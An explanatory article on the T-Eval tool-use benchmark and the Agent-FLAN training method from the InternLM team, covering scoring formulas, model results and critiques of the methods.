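# T-Eval and Agent-FLAN: the InternLM team's research on testing and training tool-using language models

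## What steps make up tool use, and how does T-Eval score each one?

*T-Eval* and *Agent-FLAN* study how large language models use software tools. A language model only produces text, so to look up a flat or search a database, it has to write a request that another program can carry out and then interpret the result. At the end of 2023, open models, which anyone could download, were much worse at this than commercial ones such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Chen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *T-Eval*, built a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with rules for scoring them) to find out which part of the process a model gets wrong. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-FLAN*, then studied how to train an open model to use tools better without also making it call them when they aren't needed.

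Many of the same people worked on the T-Eval test, the Agent-FLAN training data and InternLM2, Shanghai AI Laboratory's own open model. Zehui Chen, of the University of Science and Technology of China and Shanghai AI Laboratory, is the first author of both the T-Eval and Agent-FLAN papers, and seven of Agent-FLAN's eight authors had also worked on T-Eval. *T-Eval* went online on 21 December 2023, and Chen and colleagues published it at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in Bangkok in August 2024. Agent-FLAN appeared in March 2024. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) appeared the same month, and its long author list includes eight of the eleven T-Eval authors and six of the eight from Agent-FLAN.

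### One request, from tool call to trajectory

Chen and colleagues illustrate most of the benchmark with one request. A researcher in sustainable energy wants to find properties in Berlin and review up to three of them. The researcher also wants to find articles on solar energy in the preprint archive arXiv and get the bibliographic details of up to three.

No single program does all this. The model starts with a list of tools and their descriptions, among them a function named AirbnbSearch.search_property_by_place. A tool call is text in which the model names such a function and gives its parameters (the inputs the function needs), so that software can run it. Here there is one parameter, the place, and its value is Berlin. Tool calls often use JSON, a strict text format of named fields, in which this one could look as follows:

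```
{"name": "AirbnbSearch.search_property_by_place", "args": {"place": "Berlin"}}
```

If the model leaves out a quotation mark or a brace in a JSON tool call, the receiving software cannot read the call at all, even if the model chose a sensible tool.

After the call runs, a short list of properties goes back into the model's input, and the model decides what to do next. An agent is a language model that calls tools and reads the results in this way over several turns. A trajectory is the full record of the agent's thoughts, actions and observations on one task. If every property and every article needs a separate call, the Berlin trajectory could include eight calls: one search and three lookups for the properties, then the same for the articles.

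Many agents of the period wrote their trajectories in the ReAct format, named for "reasoning" and "acting". The model writes a line labelled as a thought, for instance that it needs to search arXiv for papers on solar energy. It then writes the action, which is the name of the tool, and the action's input, usually in JSON. The tool's response comes back as an observation, and the cycle repeats. *WTU-EVAL* (2024), a later benchmark of whether models can tell when they need a tool, uses the same cycle, ends it with a final answer and limits the number of rounds. Chen and colleagues set a limit of 20 actions when they let models work through whole tasks.

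A model that is good enough at following instructions can use the ReAct format from instructions alone. Developers can also fine-tune a model to use it, which means training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. One such example would be a clean trajectory for the Berlin request, from the first thought to the final answer. Agent-FLAN is about how to write these examples.

### The trouble with final answers and live tools

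Suppose the agent finishes with three flats and no articles. Someone marking the final answer can see that it failed, but not whether the model never planned to search arXiv, picked the wrong function, garbled the JSON, or mistook an error message for a result. Chen and colleagues complained that existing tests either judged the final output or looked at single tool calls in isolation, so nobody could tell which step was holding a model back. This is a little harsh on ToolBench, their main example of final-output scoring, because they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that its judge, a language model, assesses the overall solution path. *ToolEyes* (2024), a benchmark from the following month, makes much the same complaint about earlier tests that looked only at the outcome of tool selection.

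Live tools were the other problem. If a test sends real requests to a property site, the flats on offer change from week to week and the site may be down on some days, so models tested at different times don't face the same conditions. An October 2023 survey, *Evaluating Large Language Models*, had already stressed that comparing models requires the same version of each API, the interface through which one program calls another.

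T-Eval handles both difficulties by pairing each request with a reference solution, a recorded trajectory that includes the tools' responses and that human annotators have checked. T-Eval writes a request as (T, q), where T is the list of tools and q is the query. The solution is a sequence of steps (tᵢ, aᵢ, oᵢ, rᵢ), each made up of a thought, an action, an observation and a review, followed by a final answer. An action consists of the tool's name and its arguments. The review is an addition to the ReAct cycle and records whether the tool's response achieved the goal of the thought.

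The evaluator can then start a test at any step in this sequence. To test a model on step four, it supplies steps one to three from the reference solution and scores only what the model writes next. No tool has to run, and a mistake at step two can't lower the score at step four.

### The six abilities

Planning happens before any tool runs. The model receives the Berlin request and the complete tool list, then writes out every planned tool call in order. The identifiers of the properties it will look up are not available yet, so the instructions allow it to make up the arguments.

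To score the plan, the evaluator compares every predicted action i with every reference action j:

S(i, j) = 0.75 × sim(toolᵢ, toolⱼ) + 0.25 × sim(argsᵢ, argsⱼ)

The similarity function, sim, comes from Sentence-BERT, a model that turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 for identical texts and usually near 0 for unrelated ones. Two actions count as a possible match if S is above 0.7. A matching algorithm pairs each predicted action with at most one reference action. The evaluator then finds the longest sequence of matched actions that appears in the same order in both plans, even if other actions come between them.

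If that sequence has length l, precision p is l divided by the number of predicted actions, and recall r is l divided by the number of reference actions. The plan score is their harmonic mean, known as F1:

plan score = 2pr / (p + r)

If a reference plan has five actions and a predicted plan has six, and three match in the right order, precision is 3/6 = 0.5 and recall is 3/5 = 0.6, so the score is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.545. Adding needless calls lowers precision, while leaving out the arXiv half of the request lowers recall. Calling the right tools in the wrong order lowers both.

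With these weights, a predicted action with exactly the right tool name scores at least 0.75, which is over the threshold whatever its arguments are. A plan to search for properties in Madrid would therefore pass about as surely as a plan to search in Berlin. A wrong tool can also count as a match if its arguments are identical and its name similarity is just above 0.6. In practice the plan score mostly measures whether the model chooses the right tools and puts them in the right order. That seems defensible for a task in which the model has to make up some of the arguments, but the score doesn't measure whether the plan would actually run.

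The next three abilities concern a single step in the middle of a trajectory. For "reason", the model is given the tool list, the request and the steps so far, and must write the next thought. At the start of the Berlin request, the reference thought is "Find properties in Berlin." The score is the Sentence-BERT similarity between the reference thought and the model's, so a sensible thought worded quite differently can lose marks.

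For "retrieve", the model must name the next tool. It scores 1 if the name matches the one in the reference solution and 0 otherwise.

In the "understand" step, the model fills in the parameters. It has to work out from the request and the documentation that the place is Berlin, and the evaluator again scores the answer by sentence similarity. This is reasonable for a search phrase, since "solar energy" and "solar power" would bring back similar articles, but less suitable for a date or an identifier, where a slightly different value is wrong.

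"Instruct" requires almost no reasoning. The evaluator names the function and states that the place is Berlin, so the model only has to write the call in the prescribed format. A valid format earns 0.5. The other 0.5 is multiplied by the share of parameters that are correct, so a well-formed call with three of its four parameters right would score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875. A call in a broken format scores 0, even if it includes the right city. With only one parameter, as in the Berlin search, the possible scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, and a correctly formatted search for the wrong city scores 0.5.

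Last comes "review". The model sees the goal of a step, the tool it called, the arguments and the response, and picks one of five verdicts:

- success
- internal error, when the tool itself has malfunctioned
- input error, when the tool or its parameters don't suit the task
- irrelevant response
- unable to accomplish, when the task turns out to be impossible or the response is empty

In T-Eval's example, the goal is to print the details of the film *The Battle at Lake Changjin*, but the call asks for *Inception*, and the tool returns a message that it cannot find *Inception*. The mismatch between goal and call points to an input error, although a hasty reader might choose "unable to accomplish". A correct verdict scores 1 and any other scores 0, so guessing at random among the five possible verdicts would get about 20%.

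### Two versions of the same test

Chen and colleagues found that some models, especially small ones, often gave answers that the scoring software could not parse. If the test used only strict JSON, these models would have scored very low on everything, whether or not they could plan or reason. So T-Eval tests every ability except review in two versions, an easier one in a loose "string" format and a harder one in JSON. Review is multiple choice and needs only one version.

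The string version of the instruct task is only relatively loose. According to the code page for *T-Eval* (2023), hosted by the OpenCompass project, the model must write three labelled lines for the goal, the function's name and the arguments. The arguments still have to be in JSON, on a single line.

The two versions test reason, retrieve and understand differently. In the JSON version, the model writes one output with three fields (the next thought, the tool's name and the parameters), and the evaluator takes all three scores from it. The model has to choose the tool and parameters based on its own thought, so if the thought is wrong, they will probably be wrong too. An output that the software can't parse puts all three scores at risk.

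The string version asks these as separate questions and gives the model hints. For retrieve, the evaluator supplies the reference thought, "Find properties in Berlin.", and asks only for the tool. For understand, it supplies both the thought and the tool's name, and asks for the value of the place parameter. This is much easier, because the model only has to fill in a parameter after all the earlier decisions have been made for it. So when a model does far worse in JSON than in string format, the loss of these hints may be part of the reason, along with trouble with JSON.

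T-Eval is not quite consistent about how strict the JSON version is. In the main text, it describes that version as requiring, for example, an exact match on tool name and parameters. But the scoring rules listed in the appendix use sentence similarity to score the parameters for understand in both formats. The appendix is probably the better guide because it is far more specific.

### From eleven scores to one

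Each model gets eleven scores, two for each of five abilities (one per format) and one for review. T-Eval describes the overall score only as an average of the metrics on all subsets, which could be calculated in a few different ways. GPT-4's results, from tests run in the first ten days of December 2023, show which calculation was used.

| Ability | String | JSON | Average | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
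| Instruct | 96.7 | 95.9 | 96.30 | 2,660 |
| Plan | 88.9 | 86.7 | 87.80 | 553 |
| Reason | 65.6 | 65.1 | 65.35 | 6,426 |
| Retrieve | 91.3 | 86.6 | 88.95 | 6,426 |
| Understand | 83.2 | 88.3 | 85.75 | 6,753 |
| Review | 94.5 (one version only) | | 94.50 | 487 |

The mean of the six averages is 86.4, which matches the overall score that Chen and colleagues report, while the mean of the eleven scores is 85.7. The overall score therefore gives each of the six abilities equal weight, regardless of its number of test cases. Review has 487 cases and understand has 6,753, so a single review question affects the overall score about fourteen times as much as a single understand question.

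### Where the questions came from

The Berlin request is slightly odd for a person to make because it states a profession, combines two unrelated errands and limits each to three items. These features all come from how the team made the questions.

The team began with 15 tools from six domains: research, travel, entertainment, web, life and finance. (They report choosing one or two per domain, which would make twelve at most, so some domains must have more or the list of domains is incomplete.) A tool can contain several functions. The map tool has one each for distances, routes, coordinates and nearby places. The team wrote the documentation by hand because they did not trust the quality of the descriptions in ToolBench and did not want bad documentation to make a model fail.

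For each batch of questions, the team drew two or three tools at random and had GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, draft queries that needed them. Each query had to fit a common role in daily life, use every tool drawn and ask for no more than three items. It also had to include all the details the functions required, without naming any function. To add variety, the team shuffled the documentation and changed the example queries between batches. GPT-4 then revised the drafts, replacing invented identifiers and placeholders with real information so that the tools could carry out the requests.

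GPT-3.5 also produced the solutions, working in three roles. A planner decided what to do next, an executor wrote the tool call and ran it, and a reviewer judged from the response whether the task was done. T-Eval reports that splitting the work this way produced significantly fewer errors than having one model do everything in the ReAct manner, but gives no figures. The live tools mattered only at this stage, since their responses were recorded.

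Human annotators then reviewed the results in two rounds and kept 553 of the 1,500 machine-generated pairs of request and solution. The appendix lists 533 instead, but this is very likely an error, since the planning subset has 553 cases and each request should yield one plan.

The reference solutions average 5.8 tool calls per request, and splitting them as described above yields 23,305 test cases. *Enhancing LLM Tool Use with High-quality Instruction Data from Knowledge Graph* (2025), which uses T-Eval, reports the same number of cases and calls it the largest tool-use benchmark available. OpenCompass added a Chinese version in January 2024, and in February it released new data along with a subset one fifth the size for faster testing. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same release and the same language.

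## What did T-Eval reveal about language models, and how far can its scores be trusted?

*T-Eval* tested 20 models in December 2023: three commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and 17 open models. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the results show how models handled tools at the time. Each pair of figures below gives the string score and then the JSON score. The number in an open model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

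| Model | Overall | Instruct | Understand | Retrieve | Reason | Plan | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 96.7 / 95.9 | 83.2 / 88.3 | 91.3 / 86.6 | 65.6 / 65.1 | 88.9 / 86.7 | 94.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.0 | 94.1 / 99.1 | 82.9 / 88.1 | 98.3 / 86.2 | 65.2 / 70.3 | 86.6 / 86.6 | 75.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 78.8 | 97.7 / 97.8 | 74.9 / 82.0 | 76.5 / 78.2 | 62.9 / 62.8 | 87.1 / 84.9 | 70.4 |
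| Qwen-72B | 71.4 | 27.8 / 98.3 | 84.5 / 66.1 | 76.8 / 65.0 | 63.5 / 55.4 | 85.1 / 73.4 | 80.3 |
| Qwen-14B | 66.3 | 49.7 / 97.6 | 65.0 / 64.3 | 95.9 / 55.3 | 58.6 / 46.1 | 79.6 / 69.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen-7B | 59.5 | 28.7 / 94.2 | 77.7 / 46.1 | 89.0 / 35.3 | 56.4 / 34.1 | 66.2 / 63.1 | 61.6 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 56.5 | 68.0 / 78.0 | 80.1 / 39.2 | 73.7 / 28.5 | 51.3 / 31.3 | 65.6 / 39.0 | 61.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.0 | 59.7 / 63.6 | 79.8 / 18.1 | 92.6 / 11.0 | 63.0 / 15.3 | 77.2 / 64.9 | 63.2 |
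| Llama2-70B | 53.0 | 84.5 / 73.4 | 67.3 / 22.3 | 62.0 / 17.1 | 44.7 / 17.5 | 58.0 / 63.1 | 62.8 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 51.4 | 63.3 / 80.8 | 79.9 / 35.6 | 66.5 / 24.0 | 48.2 / 24.1 | 46.9 / 38.5 | 54.8 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 50.3 | 8.0 / 51.7 | 80.5 / 31.5 | 84.5 / 26.9 | 56.6 / 27.1 | 69.5 / 52.1 | 57.3 |
| WizardLM-13B | 49.0 | 14.1 / 65.5 | 64.0 / 31.6 | 68.5 / 22.2 | 36.0 / 25.2 | 77.7 / 40.8 | 71.5 |
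| Vicuna-13B | 48.1 | 67.0 / 30.8 | 73.0 / 58.8 | 19.8 / 20.9 | 56.3 / 49.1 | 25.8 / 54.0 | 60.8 |
| InternLM-7B | 45.8 | 48.4 / 29.9 | 70.4 / 30.2 | 72.1 / 22.2 | 48.8 / 25.0 | 67.7 / 43.1 | 46.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 44.8 | 65.3 / 30.8 | 66.8 / 54.2 | 12.4 / 32.6 | 47.6 / 49.9 | 13.4 / 47.8 | 58.5 |
| WizardLM-70B | 44.2 | 9.6 / 31.7 | 66.1 / 61.1 | 38.3 / 56.2 | 38.4 / 47.0 | 81.5 / 42.7 | 28.7 |
| AgentLM-7B | 41.4 | 80.8 / 13.1 | 66.4 / 26.1 | 70.2 / 13.8 | 50.1 / 17.5 | 53.1 / 15.9 | 44.8 |
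| Llama2-13B | 37.3 | 66.7 / 0.0 | 45.7 / 13.1 | 42.7 / 6.6 | 42.4 / 10.5 | 48.7 / 65.1 | 53.0 |
| CodeLLaMA-7B | 28.6 | 96.0 / 0.9 | 25.4 / 1.4 | 3.6 / 1.2 | 28.7 / 0.9 | 61.4 / 44.3 | 40.0 |
| Llama2-7B | 27.4 | 68.7 / 0.2 | 36.8 / 12.1 | 30.3 / 3.5 | 37.1 / 7.1 | 47.0 / 9.1 | 38.6 |

GPT-4 scored highest on T-Eval, with GPT-3.5 close behind. The best open model, Alibaba's Qwen-72B, was 15 points below GPT-4. Shanghai AI Laboratory's own first-generation model, InternLM-7B, came fifth among the nine smallest models, and Meta's Llama2-7B came last.

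The team concluded that scores rise steadily with model size. This is true of the two families it plotted, Llama 2 and Qwen, but Baichuan2 and WizardLM both got worse in their larger versions. Baichuan2's drop comes entirely from the instruct test, where the 13B model scored only 8.0 in the string version. On the other five abilities together, it did slightly better than the 7B model. (The team's text gives the 13B model 65.6 for planning in string format, but that is the 7B model's score.)

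### Formats, tool choice and tool responses

The team singled out three weaknesses in the open models, the most obvious being trouble with strict formatting. Qwen-72B scored 84.5 on understand in the string version, slightly above GPT-4, but only 66.1 in JSON, where GPT-4 scored 88.3. Being able to write JSON also didn't guarantee good scores on other tasks in that format. ChatGLM3-6B scored 80.8 on instruct in JSON, where it only had to put given values into a template, but 24.1 on reason in JSON. The team advised training models on the format and the task together.

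JSON isn't always the harder format, though. All three Qwen models scored above 94 on instruct in JSON and below 50 in the supposedly easier string version. If Qwen-72B had handled the string template as well as JSON, its overall score would have been about 77, closing more than a third of its gap with GPT-4.

The open models also had trouble choosing the right tool when they had to answer in JSON. Qwen-72B picked the reference tool 65.0% of the time, against 86.2% for GPT-3.5. But in the string version, Mistral-7B scored 92.6 and Qwen-14B 95.9, both above GPT-4. That version supplies the reference thought, so these models could evidently find the tool once they knew the next step. Mistral-7B scored 11.0 in JSON, probably more because it failed to produce readable output than because it misunderstood the tools, since its reason score also fell sharply in JSON.

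The last weakness was judging tool responses. Ten of the 17 open models scored between 53 and 64 on review, while GPT-4 scored 94.5. This result is easier to trust because the model only has to pick a letter, so formatting matters less. Qwen-72B, an open model, beat both GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, so the gap isn't simply between open and commercial models.

### What the training-data comparison can support

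Several of the models started out as Llama 2 and then had further training on different material. The *T-Eval* team compared them to see which material helps with tool use. Vicuna's developers used conversations that people had shared from chatbots, and WizardLM's used instructions rewritten to be more complex and varied. CodeLLaMA had extra training on code, and AgentLM on agent data. (AgentLM comes from AgentTuning, a 2023 method that Agent-FLAN later built on.)

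Among the 7B models, Vicuna scored 44.8, AgentLM 41.4 and CodeLLaMA 28.6, compared with 27.4 for Llama 2 itself. The team concluded that agent data may help more than code, but that good general instruction data is also needed. At 70B, WizardLM scored 44.2, below Llama 2's 53.0, which the team took as a sign that general instruction data helps larger models less, or even hurts them.

Separate groups trained these models in their own ways, so the kind of data is only one of several differences between them. A controlled experiment would have meant training the same starting model on equal amounts of each kind of data, with the same settings.

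Models with similar overall scores can also differ greatly in their string and JSON results. AgentLM-7B averages 64.1 over the five string tests and Vicuna-7B only 41.1, but in JSON AgentLM averages 17.3 and Vicuna 43.1. AgentLM's training seems to have helped it in some layouts and not in others.

WizardLM-70B is a similar case. It beats Llama2-70B on plan, reason, retrieve and understand, but scores lower overall because of review and especially instruct, where it averages about 21 against Llama2-70B's 79. Its lower overall score is therefore weak evidence that training on complex instructions made a large model worse at using tools.

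### Step scores and whole tasks

T-Eval is only useful if models that do well on separate steps also do well on complete tasks. To check this, the team had several open models work through whole requests in the ReAct format. Following ToolBench's method, GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with GPT-3.5's, and the model's win rate was the share of comparisons it won. The team found "similar trends" in win rates and T-Eval scores but did not report a correlation coefficient.

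With GPT-4 as the judge, Qwen-7B had a win rate of 52%, about level with GPT-3.5, but it scored only 59.5 on T-Eval to GPT-3.5's 84.0. The team says that win rates are sometimes inaccurate, and cites earlier work on human judgments as evidence of a real gap between the two models. This may be right, but the team still counts win rates as support for T-Eval where the two agree.

Another possible explanation for Qwen-7B's good results on whole tasks is that the ReAct trials had looser format requirements. The model scored 89.0 on retrieve in the string version but only 35.3 in JSON. Human ratings of the disputed answers would help settle this.

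Even accurate step scores don't directly show how often a model will complete whole tasks, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. If a model picks the right tool 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will pick the right tool in all six steps of a six-step task only about 53% of the time.

### The string–JSON gap and the answer key

GPT-3.5's results suggest how much the hints in the string version help. The model handled JSON well, scoring 99.1 on instruct, and it did better on reason in JSON than in string format. But its retrieve score fell from 98.3 in string format to 86.2 in JSON, most likely because the JSON version didn't include the reference thought.

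On the understand test, both GPT models scored about five points higher in JSON, although they had less help. Perhaps the similarity measure gives higher scores when comparing a whole set of named parameters than a single value. For a model like Qwen-72B, the gap between its string and JSON scores therefore reflects both formatting trouble and the loss of hints, and possibly a different standard of comparison. Testing the string format without the hints would help separate these effects.

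T-Eval's answer key may favour GPT-3.5, the model that wrote it. In the string version of retrieve, a model reads a thought that GPT-3.5 wrote for the reference solution and has to name the tool that GPT-3.5 chose. GPT-3.5 scored 98.3 on this and GPT-4 scored 91.3. The bias is an inference that the team did not test, and there is some evidence against it. GPT-4 was slightly ahead on retrieve in JSON, and Qwen-14B did nearly as well as GPT-3.5 in the string version.

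Every model scores oddly low on reason. GPT-3.5 has the best score in the table, 70.3, and GPT-4 scores around 65. This is probably partly because models lose marks for wording a good thought differently from the reference. They also lose marks for a good thought about a different step. In the request about Berlin flats and solar energy articles, starting with the articles would be just as sensible, but a model that did so in the JSON version would lose marks on reason and get 0 on retrieve.

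### What the test leaves out

Because T-Eval supplies the earlier steps, a model never has to deal with its own mistakes. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how far an agent gets before its first invalid call and whether it recovers afterwards. In one experiment, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick followed an unchecked plan and made at least one invalid call in 190 of 200 tasks. It still completed 138 of those 190, a kind of recovery that T-Eval cannot detect. T-Eval also scores models against a reference, and Rezaeian and colleagues point out that such scoring can penalise other sequences of calls that would have worked.

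T-Eval also doesn't test whether a model can recognize when it needs no tool. Every request requires several tools by design, so a model that tends to call tools unnecessarily loses no points for doing so. Choosing a tool may also be easier than in practice, because the team built each request around only two or three tools.

*GTA* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which two members of the T-Eval team co-wrote, criticizes tool tests for often relying on AI-generated queries and dummy tools. Both criticisms largely apply to T-Eval. GTA's own test has 229 tasks with human-written queries, working tools and real images. GPT-4 completed fewer than half of them, and most models completed fewer than a quarter. These figures aren't comparable with T-Eval's, which give credit for separate steps, but they make GPT-4's T-Eval score of 86.4 much less convincing as evidence that it has mastered tool use.

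### Scores since 2023

Other researchers have continued to use T-Eval. *ToLeaP* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a platform that runs seven tool-use benchmarks. *Enhancing LLM Tool Use with High-quality Instruction Data from Knowledge Graph* (2025) uses it to test a new kind of training data. The ToLeaP figures below are averages of its separate scores, calculated the same way as T-Eval's overall score.

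| Model | ToLeaP | Knowledge-graph study |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.0 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.5 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.1 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 78.4 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | – | 86.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | – | 86.9 |
| GPT-4o | – | 80.1 |
| ToolACE-8B | 40.9 | 28.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 33.0 | – |

ToLeaP also lists scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but these are identical to the 2023 scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they were almost certainly copied.

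The two studies nearly agree on Llama-3.1-8B but differ by 11 points on Qwen2.5-7B. Much of that difference comes from Qwen's understand score, which averages 48.0 in one study and 75.6 in the other. The setup may be the cause, because anyone testing an open model has to specify the markers that separate the turns of a conversation, and it is easy to get them wrong. The ToLeaP team found one such mistake in T-Eval's own template for Llama 2, where a closing marker had a backslash instead of a forward slash. If the mistake was already there in December 2023, it may have lowered Llama 2's scores.

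The data may differ too. The *T-Eval* code page lists v2 files in its download instructions, but OpenCompass doesn't explain there how the questions changed in the February 2024 release. One example command for commercial models uses the v2 instruct file, while the matching command for open models still uses v1, so someone copying both would test the two groups on different files.

Some of the low scores are hard to trust. In ToLeaP, QwQ-32B and four other reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, scored exactly 0 on understand in string format. Even a poor answer would normally have some similarity to the reference, so the scoring software probably failed to find their answers. ToolACE-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on tool calls, slightly outscored the original model on single-turn calls in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, another common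 benchmark. But it scored close to 0 on T-Eval's instruct test, presumably because it had learned a different format.

High scores also need some caution, because a model's training may resemble the test. The best result in the knowledge-graph study is 87.2, by a version of Qwen2.5-14B fine-tuned on 2,000 examples. The training tasks were to identify the goal of the current step, choose the next tool, plan the whole request, or judge a tool's response, which closely matches four of T-Eval's six abilities. The tools are different, and a 7B model trained on the same data also improved on general tests, so the gain probably doesn't come only from practicing T-Eval's tasks. But the reason score rose from 69.0 to 77.7, the highest in the study, and some of that increase may come from learning to phrase thoughts the way T-Eval does.

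T-Eval no longer separates the top-scoring models well. The fine-tuned 14B model, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and the original GPT-4 are within 0.8 points of each other. The open models in this group date from 2024 or are fine-tuned versions of 2024 models, so we would probably learn very little from the overall scores of the much stronger models of late 2026. Many models score above 98 on Instruct, which is close to its ceiling. Review scores still vary, from 68.2 for Qwen2-72B to 89.1 for Qwen2.5-72B, but Review has only 487 questions, so a difference of four or five points between two models could be chance.

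## How does Agent-FLAN rewrite training data, and what did each change add?

In December 2023, most open models scored much lower on T-Eval when they had to answer in JSON. Three months later, in *Agent-FLAN*, Chen and colleagues examined the fine-tuning examples as a possible cause. They rewrote the examples as ordinary conversation and changed how much the model trained on each ability. They also added requests that the model should answer without calling a tool. All experiments below use Llama2-7B, which had come last on T-Eval.

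### What the training losses suggested

During fine-tuning, the model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) in an example, and the loss measures how far off its predictions are. Chen and colleagues compared the loss on ReAct examples from ToolBench with the loss on ordinary conversation. On the ReAct examples, the format loss soon fell to 0.04, while the content loss was still 0.54. If these are average log losses, as is usual, the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 96% for the format and 58% for the content.

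The team concluded that the model overfits to the fixed layout and learns too little of the reasoning inside it. This is plausible, but the two losses would differ even in a model that had learned everything well, because the label "Action" always follows the thought in the ReAct format and is easy to predict, while the thought itself can be worded in many ways. A better test is to train the model on the same material in another layout and see whether its performance improves.

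The team then split the loss by four of T-Eval's abilities: instruct, retrieve, understand and reason. The model learned to produce the format fastest. Choosing the tool and filling in the parameters took longer, and writing the thoughts was hardest. Thoughts are also the least predictable text, so difficulty probably doesn't explain all of this ordering. Still, it gave the team a reason to devote less of the training data to formats and tool names.

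The team was also concerned about hallucinated actions, in which a model calls a tool, or writes text imitating a call, when no call is wanted or the tool doesn't exist. AgentTuning, the method behind AgentLM, had mixed agent data with general conversations. This raised scores, but the team found that it did little to stop hallucinated actions. Some models kept to their training format whatever the user asked, or called nonexistent functions when a question hinted at them.

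### From a ReAct block to a conversation

Take the arXiv half of the Berlin request. In the ReAct format, the model writes the whole step at once, roughly like this:

```
Thought: I need to find papers on solar energy.
Action: ArxivSearch
Action Input: {"query": "solar energy"}
```

Agent-FLAN breaks this block into several short exchanges. The model first writes the thought as a plain sentence, without the label, then names the arXiv search tool in a separate reply. The team inserted short prompts for the parameter values, so the model can answer "solar energy" without braces or field names. The tool's response arrives as another message, and the model moves on to the next step.

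The training loss covers only the assistant's text, so the model reads the inserted prompts without learning to produce them. This makes it less likely to overfit to these prompts, which also have a fixed format.

Agent-FLAN only partly departs from the advice in *T-Eval* to train the format and the task together. It mostly separates the two, but a tenth of its agent data stays in the ReAct format, and the team added 2,000 examples that ask for an answer in ReAct or JSON. A model still needs this practice because much of the software around agents expects a complete call in a fixed layout.

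According to Chen and colleagues, the tenth of the data in ReAct format improves performance, and a small amount of format practice is enough. They don't give scores with and without that tenth, so it's hard to tell how much Agent-FLAN still depends on training the format and the task together.

### Where the examples came from

The agent data consists of 24,703 examples, of which 22,867 come from ToolBench. The other 1,836 come from AgentInstruct, the data set behind AgentTuning, and cover six kinds of task:

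| Source | Task | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | Calling online tools | 22,867 |
| Database | Querying and changing databases | 538 |
| WebShop | Online shopping | 351 |
| ALFWorld | Household tasks in a text-based world | 336 |
| Knowledge Graph | Looking up linked facts | 300 |
| Operating System | Working at a command line | 195 |
| Mind2Web | Using websites | 116 |

The team removed examples that didn't follow the layout of thought, action and input. From ToolBench, they kept only examples with a final answer, and dropped those that began with a statement that the model had already tried the task. ToolBench contains such examples because its search method goes back and tries other routes. About a tenth of ToolBench remained.

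Following AgentTuning, the team mixed the agent data in equal parts with general conversations from ShareGPT, where people post their exchanges with chatbots, and trained the model for a single pass over the mixture. According to the project's code page, they started from the chat version of Llama 2, which already had some training in conversation.

ToolBench makes up 93% of the agent examples, so Agent-FLAN mainly trains models to call online tools, with a little practice at other agent tasks.

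### How much practice for each ability

Splitting a trajectory into pieces lets developers use more of some pieces than others. Agent-FLAN's final weights are 1 for reasoning, 0.25 for retrieval and 0.75 for understanding. If the team started with equal numbers of each, the training data would contain one tool choice and three sets of parameters for every four thoughts. The weights don't include the instruct ability, which the 2,000 format examples and the remaining ReAct data cover.

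The split also has no separate category for planning or review. The lack of a review category is a little surprising, because T-Eval had found that most open models were poor at judging tool responses.

To test the rewriting and the weights, the team trained Llama2-7B on several versions of the data. They measured the results on T-Eval and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

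| Training data | Tokens (millions) | T-Eval | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct format (baseline) | 19.2 | 61.8 | 25.4 |
| Conversation, all abilities in full | 37.3 | 64.9 | 27.9 |
| Half the reasoning data | 32.4 | 63.8 | 27.4 |
| Half the retrieval data | 36.2 | 65.3 | 29.0 |
| Half the understanding data | 35.4 | 64.6 | 28.1 |
| Half the instruct data | 28.4 | 65.9 | 27.5 |
| Weighted mixture | 18.1 | 66.3 | 28.5 |

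The baseline matches the team's own version of AgentTuning, which used the same amount of data. Llama2-7B scored 27.4 on T-Eval before any of this training. Training on the baseline's agent data added 34.4 points, most of the total improvement, and the rewriting and weighting added another 4.5.

Changing to the conversation format added 3.1 points on T-Eval and 2.5 on HotpotQA, but this version had nearly twice as many tokens as the baseline, so the extra text may account for some of the gain. The weighted mixture had about 6% fewer tokens than the baseline and still scored 4.5 points higher on T-Eval and 3.1 higher on HotpotQA, so extra text can't explain the combined gain from these changes.

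It's unclear how much the conversation format and the weights each contributed. A run with the conversation format, equal weights and about 19 million tokens would have helped to separate their effects.

The T-Eval gain may also come partly from the test's question format. The string version of T-Eval has separate questions for the thought, the tool and the parameters, much like the rewritten training data. The model may have become better at answering that kind of question as well as at using tools. HotpotQA doesn't use these separate questions, so its smaller gain is a useful check on this.

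### What the half-size mixtures can show

Chen and colleagues concluded from the half-size mixtures that reasoning and understanding data help most. The results reasonably support this for reasoning data, since halving it lowered T-Eval by 1.1 points and HotpotQA by 0.5. Halving the understanding data lowered T-Eval by only 0.3 points and raised HotpotQA by 0.2, which is very weak support for giving understanding three times the weight of retrieval.

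Retrieval data seems easy to cut, because the T-Eval and HotpotQA scores both rose when the team halved it. That mixture scored higher than the final mixture on HotpotQA, 29.0 to 28.5. The result for instruct data was mixed, with T-Eval up 1.0 and HotpotQA down 0.4.

These differences are all about one point or less, and the team gives only one score for each mixture and doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs. Repeating the runs with different random seeds could easily change the ranking, so I would put little weight on the exact ratio of 1 : 0.25 : 0.75.

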